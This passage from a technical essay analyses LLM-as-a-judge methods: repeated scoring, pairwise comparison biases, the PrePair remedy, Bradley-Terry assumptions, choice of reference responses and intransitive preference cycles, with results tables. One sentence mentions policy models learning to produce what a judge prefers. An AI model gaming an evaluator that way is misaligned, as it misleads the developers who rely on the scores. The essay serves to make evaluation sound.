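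With a fixed total of n = km calls, this equals (mA + B)/n, which is smallest when m is 1, because a new opponent reduces both kinds of noise and a repeated question reduces only B. Repeating a question makes sense only when there are no new opponents left to compare against, or when each response has only a few fixed references. If the judge answers without reasoning and its token probabilities are available, B is already close to zero and repeating gains almost nothing.

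Repeating a judgment helps more with direct scores, where there are no opponents to vary. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested repetition on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the judge must find the one correct answer among four. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a tie for first place counted as a mistake.

| Judge and method | Accuracy | Cost |
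|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score per answer | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one score, with a criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4, mean of eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, mean of eight, with a criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, mean of eight | 84.8% | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, mean of eight, with a criterion | 85.8% | 1.3 |

A one-sentence criterion stating what matters for that type of question, such as whether the mathematical steps are correct, adds two or three points for GPT-5.4 at almost no cost. Eight scores cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges for the prompt once. Three scores captured about 70% of the gain from eight.

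Most of the gain from repetition seems to come from breaking ties. When GPT-5.4 scored each answer eight times instead of once, the share of questions with a tie fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. Clear winners from a single score were correct about 90% of the time, compared with 85% for eight scores, which also had to decide the harder cases. Choosing randomly between tied answers would have recovered part of the gain without any extra scoring. The benefit of breaking ties won't carry over fully to pairwise comparison, where ties are less common.

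When each judge gave eight scores, Claude Haiku 4.5 beat GPT-5.4 for about a quarter of the cost. However, Lail and Markham had turned off the models' reasoning, and reasoning might have helped GPT-5.4 more.

Estimates vary of when the gains from repeating a judgment level off. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked judges the same questions 50 times and found diminishing returns after about 20 repeats, far more than three. It measured the reliability of verdicts, which can keep improving after their accuracy has stopped improving.

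### Biases that comparison strengthens

*The Coin Flip Judge?* also found that forcing a judge to choose between two responses makes differences in quality appear where none exist. Seeing two responses together can also draw a judge's attention to the wrong difference. Jeong and colleagues measured this with LLMBar-Adversarial, which has 319 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. They also used 1,131 human judgments of ordinary responses from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people when it scored the responses separately and when it compared them.

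| Judge | Adversarial: separate | Adversarial: compared | MT-Bench: separate | MT-Bench: compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Comparison helped with ordinary responses but hurt with deceptive ones. Part of its lead on MT-Bench may come from ties, since responses were scored separately in whole numbers. But on a third collection, where the separate scores used token probabilities and so rarely tied, comparison led by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.3 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

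On the adversarial pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo chose correctly only 36% of the time, worse than chance. If a judge picks the wrong response in most comparisons, averaging more of them makes the wrong result more certain. In a larger set, a response that looks impressive but ignores the instruction would keep winning, and comparing every pair would give it a precise but undeserved high score.

Jeong and colleagues read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the worse response, even though the judge had preferred it. In one case, the instruction asked for an example of artificial intelligence. The judge chose a response that listed many applications over one that described a single robotic vacuum cleaner, because the list was broader. Asking for an explanation before the verdict didn't reliably improve accuracy, and it lowered GPT-4o-mini's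 accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 68.0% to 63.0%.

Their remedy, PrePair, has the judge write a short assessment of each response without seeing the other. The judge then gets both responses and both assessments in one prompt and chooses between the responses.

| Judge | Adversarial: compared | Adversarial: PrePair | MT-Bench: compared | MT-Bench: PrePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36.1% | 54.2% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
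| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 80.9% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

The gain in accuracy comes from writing the assessments separately. When GPT-3.5-turbo wrote them in the same format but with both responses in view, its accuracy on the adversarial pairs was only 37.6%.

PrePair needs one extra call per response, because the judge can reuse each assessment in every comparison. For 16 summaries, it adds 16 calls to the 240 needed to compare every pair in both orders, though the assessments also make every comparison prompt longer. When a response is compared with three references in both orders, PrePair adds one call to the six.

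PrePair helps weak judges most. It raised GPT-3.5-turbo's score on the adversarial pairs by 18 points but GPT-4o's by only 0.3, and it lowered the scores of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 on ordinary responses by about three points each. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current judge may gain little from PrePair. The method makes most sense when the judge is small, or when the responses come from a model that has learned to produce what the judge prefers and so resemble the adversarial pairs more than ordinary answers.

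## Whether a score depends on which opponents a response met

Merge sort never compares A with C once A has beaten B and B has beaten C. Bradley-Terry fills in the results of pairs that the judge never saw, and PairEval ranks 300 replies without comparing any two of them. All of these savings depend on one assumption: each response has a single underlying quality that decides how well it does against any opponent. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, write it as:

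pᵢⱼ = F(sᵢ − sⱼ)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the strengths of the two responses, and F is a function that rises from 0 to 1. If F is the logistic function σ, this is the Bradley-Terry model. An opponent affects the result only through its strength, so two equally strong opponents are interchangeable.

### References that are too strong or too weak

Under the Bradley-Terry model, switching to a stronger reference lowers every response's log-odds of winning by the same amount, so their order stays the same. But if the reference is so strong that nearly every response loses to it, the verdicts contain almost no information about which response is better.

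If two responses have strengths of 0 and 1, the stronger one wins 73% of their direct comparisons, and about 15 independent verdicts would put its share of wins two standard errors above half. The table shows how many verdicts each response would need against a reference for the gap between their win ratios to reach two standard errors.

| Strength of the reference | Weaker response wins | Stronger response wins | Verdicts needed for each |
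|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 31 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 117 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 763 |

Weak references cause the same problem. Separating the two responses takes as many verdicts with a reference of strength −2 as with one of strength 3, and as many with −4 as with 5. Against the reference of strength 5, exact token probabilities could still separate the responses, because one has a 1.8% chance of winning and the other 0.7%. With a single verdict each, both would almost certainly lose and end up tied.

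Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried 22 models as references, and the strongest, OpenAI's o3, was the worst choice for all five judges. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on o3 had a Kendall correlation of 32.4 with people's ranking, compared with 51.4 for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. On about 500 of the 750 requests, o3 beat every other model, so comparisons with it on those requests gave no information about the order of the other 21.

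Adding more references helps less than avoiding a bad one. Using a single random reference gave an average correlation of about 92 with the all-pairs ranking, while using o3 gave 82. Using every model as a reference could therefore add at most about eight points to the random choice, while replacing o3 with a random model adds about ten. Yet benchmarks often use a strong model as their baseline. A small trial can identify a better one. With ten requests, Don-Yehiya and colleagues could already tell that the best and worst models were among the least informative references.

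For single responses, the equivalent precaution is to choose references close in quality to the responses being tested, as PairEval's references from the test set probably were. Lawrence and colleagues use references at five quality levels, which offers similar protection because at least one should be fairly close in quality to any response.

### When two references disagree

The assumption fails if the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of strengths can explain this pattern, called an intransitive cycle.

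A cycle can arise even if every standard the judge applies is coherent. Suppose a judge ranks three responses A > B > C when it looks mainly at accuracy, B > C > A when it looks mainly at detail, and C > A > B when it looks mainly at style. If it uses each standard a third of the time, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability two-thirds. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that such a mixture explains cycles in the choices of language models.

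In the next example, responses A, B and C form a cycle, and D is a fourth response. Each row gives one response's probability of beating each of the others.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.40 | – | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | – | 0.50 |

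B scores 0.60 and A scores 0.30 when C is the only reference, but the order reverses when D is the only reference, with A at 0.80 and B at 0.40. Exhaustive comparison averages over both opponents and ranks A slightly higher. Using C and D together as references gives almost the same result, 0.55 for A and 0.50 for B, so adding a second reference removes most of the effect of the choice of reference here.

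References can also give the wrong order when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.55, A beats a reference with probability 0.70, and B beats the same reference with probability 0.80. These results fit the order A, B, reference, but the reference scores put B first. Merge sort would get the order right because it requires only that there are no cycles, while reference comparison also requires the better response to beat the reference more often.

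### How often cycles occur

After exhaustive comparison, a developer can count the cycles from the number of wins alone. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give the classical formula, where wᵢ is the number of opponents that response i beats:

cycles = M(M − 1)(M − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2

The first term is the number of groups of three, or triples. In the example, A and D have two wins each and B and C have one each, so there are 4 − 2 = 2 cycles: (A, B, C) and (A, D, C).

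Partial comparison can estimate how often cycles occur, because the rate among triples with all three results is unbiased if the pairs were chosen at random. With a fifth of the pairs, a SummEval article has only about four complete triples out of 560, but 100 articles together have about 400. Reference comparison normally can't detect cycles, because it doesn't compare the references with each other and so never completes a triple. Comparing three references with each other in both orders takes six extra calls for the whole set, and each scored response then forms three complete triples, one with each pair of references.

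Some cycles arise by chance. If three responses are equally good and the verdicts are coin flips, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, a rate of 25%. A judge that follows Bradley-Terry exactly, giving one random verdict per pair, would still produce cycles in 21% of triples whose strengths are spaced 0.5 apart and in 3% of those spaced 2 apart. A low rate of cycles is therefore compatible with a single underlying quality.

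Measured rates of cycles among single responses are mostly low. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 SummEval articles, with three verdicts per pair. For coherence, the share of triples that formed cycles ranged from 0.8% for Llama-3.1-70B to 4.1% for Mistral Small 3.1. The share of articles with at least one cycle was higher, at 33% to 50%, because eight summaries form 56 triples and a single cycle is enough for an article to count. One article was much worse than the rest, with 30% of its triples forming cycles under Mistral Small, more than coin flips would produce on average.

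Judges seem to produce more cycles when they compare long answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

Judging each pair in both orders and treating a disagreement as a tie removes most cycles. Brocai and Becker did this in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), using six judges on 200 school reading texts and 200 student essays, and found no strict cycles. Their percentages imply only about 240 triples per judge on each collection, so they could have missed a cycle rate of around 1%. Most of the inconsistencies they found were triples in which A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. This is expected if the responses differ along a single scale of quality, with A slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, and the judge notices only the larger gap between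 A and C.

Reported rates of inconsistency depend heavily on the definition. *TrustJudge* (2025), for instance, counts a triple as inconsistent if A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C.

### How much cycles harm a ranking

If cycles were distorting the scores, removing them should bring the scores closer to people's. Gupta and Kumar tested this by reversing the smallest number of verdicts that would eliminate every cycle. For coherence, the repaired ranking agreed with people more than the plain win ratio did for one judge, less for another and equally for two. Each difference was equivalent to one pair out of 28.

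Brocai and Becker explain why most contradictions do little harm. Under Bradley-Terry, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the results by the difference in strength between the two responses. The change is therefore tiny when the responses are closely matched, but a reversed verdict on an easy pair is strong evidence of a mistake. In their simulation, every judge agreed with people on 60% of pairs, but the judges whose errors fell on easy pairs produced much worse rankings.

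The real judges showed the same pattern. Gemma-3-4B chose the same reading text in both orders of presentation only 22% of the time, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.676 with people's, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 0.691. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on the pairs that people rated furthest apart correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy. Intransitivity correlated at −0.61, which was not statistically significant with so few points. A developer checking a judge should therefore first test its consistency on pairs that people rate far apart.

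A low rate of cycles doesn't show that a judge is accurate. A judge that always preferred the longer response would have no cycles. A low rate also doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. When Pokharel and colleagues had three models rank people for housing help and emergency care, Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

### Changing the baseline model

The best-known study of intransitive judges, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), concerns rankings of models over many prompts, not scores for single responses. It used 20 models' answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally compares every model with GPT-4-Turbo. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged the probabilities from the two orders.

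They first measured how often three models' answers to the same instruction produced contradictory verdicts. The table gives this rate when an average between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie and when nothing does.

| Gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo: with ties | Without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo: with ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Large, then small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
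| Small, then large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Both small | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Most of the contradictions involve ties. With GPT-4-Turbo, strict cycles were most common among three similar models, with 23 in 805 instructions. In 22 of those, reversing the order of the responses changed at least one of the three verdicts, so position bias or indecision probably explains most of them. Asking the judge to reason before choosing made its verdicts more consistent between orders but raised the number of strict cycles from 23 to 47, so a judge that reasons first may still be intransitive.

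The researchers then ranked all 20 models using each one in turn as the baseline, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20% of the models had the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models had the same position in a given pair of rankings. This test is strict because two nearly equal models that swap places both count as changed.

Occasional contradictions on single instructions averaged out, so there were no cycles between whole models. The rankings still changed with the baseline because the margins were not consistent. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o won equally often against each other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo therefore looks better than GPT-4o when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline.

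Comparing every pair of models, known as a round robin, brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. The length correction in the table is a statistical adjustment for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Agreement with Chatbot Arena | One baseline | Every pair | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 81.4 | 85.4 | 4.0 |
| Spearman, length-corrected | 95.0 | 96.4 | 1.4 |
| Kendall | 63.2 | 68.4 | 5.2 |
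| Kendall, length-corrected | 82.1 | 86.3 | 4.2 |

The round robin needs 190 comparisons per instruction instead of 19, and it put four or five more of the 190 pairs of models in the same order as people did. Correcting for length raised the baseline method's Spearman correlation by 13.6 points with no extra comparisons.

Even this small gain may not come from dealing with intransitivity. A round robin also reduces noise by giving each model many more comparisons. In addition, the usual baseline was one of the strongest models in the set, so switching to a mid-ranked baseline might have produced some of the gain. Xu and colleagues also got nearly the same correlation from a Swiss-style method that adds a new model to a leaderboard of M models by comparing it with about log₂ M of them, or five when M is 20.

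These results probably understate the problem for single responses, where odd verdicts can't cancel out over hundreds of instructions.

### Exhaustive scores depend on the set too

Comparing every pair removes the need to choose reference responses, but each response's score still depends on the other responses in the set. If each response has a single level of quality, adding or removing responses changes the win ratios but not the true order. If the judge's preferences contain cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), the order can change too.

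Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.70. Each response then has an average win probability of 0.50. The developer then adds a near-duplicate of one response that does as well as the original against the other two and draws with the original.

| Response | Original set | With a copy of B | With a copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
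| C | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Copying B puts A first, because A now has two opponents it usually beats. Copying C puts B first. In both cases, the original responses and the judge's preferences between them stay the same. This could easily happen in best-of-n selection, where one model writes all the answers and several may be almost identical. Comparing responses with stored references avoids this problem.

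Researchers who rate game-playing programs and language models have studied the same weakness. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Elo ratings are vulnerable to redundant entries. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) added eight copies to a set of eight competitors in simulations that choose comparisons adaptively, and ranking errors generally rose.

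*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes Nash averaging, which gives opponents unequal weights, chosen so that no response can beat the weighted mixture more than half the time. In the example with a copy of B, A and C each get a weight of 1/3, the two versions of B get 1/6 each, and every response's score returns to 0.50. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends this protection against copies to a wider class of games.

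Nash averaging has a serious drawback when the judge is mostly consistent. If one response beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and each response's score becomes its probability of beating that one. This is the same as using the strongest response as the only reference, which worked worst in the experiments with 22 models. Removing near-duplicates before scoring is simpler and avoids this problem.

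### Defining a score without a single quality

Exhaustive comparison and comparison with references both measure how a response does against some group of opponents. One way to handle this dependence is to make the group part of the score's definition. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines scores directly from the probabilities of winning each pair, without assuming that each response has an underlying strength that produces them. One of these scores, the Borda score, equals the average win probability from exhaustive comparison in both orders. It is well defined even if the preferences contain many cycles, but it always refers to a particular set of opponents.

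This score can be estimated without running every pair, as long as every pair has some chance of being chosen and the choice doesn't depend on the unknown result. Random partial comparison meets both conditions. A fixed set of references fails the first, because two scored responses are never compared with each other, so estimating the score requires an assumption such as single quality. For a leaderboard, drawing a new random reference from the models for each prompt would give every pair a chance of being compared.

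Frauen and colleagues also show how to use predictions for missing pairs without relying on them to be right. If π is the chance that the judge compares a pair, that pair contributes:

prediction + (result − prediction)/π, if the judge compares it

prediction alone, if it doesn't

Suppose a model predicts 0.60 for a pair whose true value is 0.80, and the judge has a one-in-five chance of comparing that pair. The pair contributes 0.60 + 0.20/0.2 = 1.60 if it is compared and 0.60 if it isn't, which averages 0.80. The prediction could come from Bradley-Terry, as long as the model is fitted without the result used to correct it. The estimate gets noisier as the judge compares a smaller share of pairs, so the method suits leaderboards with thousands of prompts better than a single set of 16 summaries.

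The same framework gives a rule for choosing which pairs to compare on a limited budget. For the Borda score with win-or-loss verdicts and equal costs, the chance of choosing a pair should be proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that one response beats the other. An even match then gets a weight of 0.5 and a 90–10 match gets 0.3, so lopsided pairs still appear fairly often. An adaptive scheme that compares only close rivals would miss any unexpected advantage a weak response has over a strong one. In a simulation, this rule reduced the Borda score's error by only about 8% compared with random sampling, a difference within the margin of uncertainty.

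Giving up the Bradley-Terry assumption also makes estimates less precise when the assumption is true. In another simulation by Frauen and colleagues, an estimator that assumed Bradley-Terry was the most accurate when the data followed that model, but not when the data departed from it. Which case applies to single responses has to be tested. When Liusie and colleagues kept only a fifth of the SummEval comparisons, soft Bradley-Terry lost less accuracy with every judge than the average probability, which doesn't need the assumption. For those summaries, assuming that each had a single quality removed much more error than it introduced.
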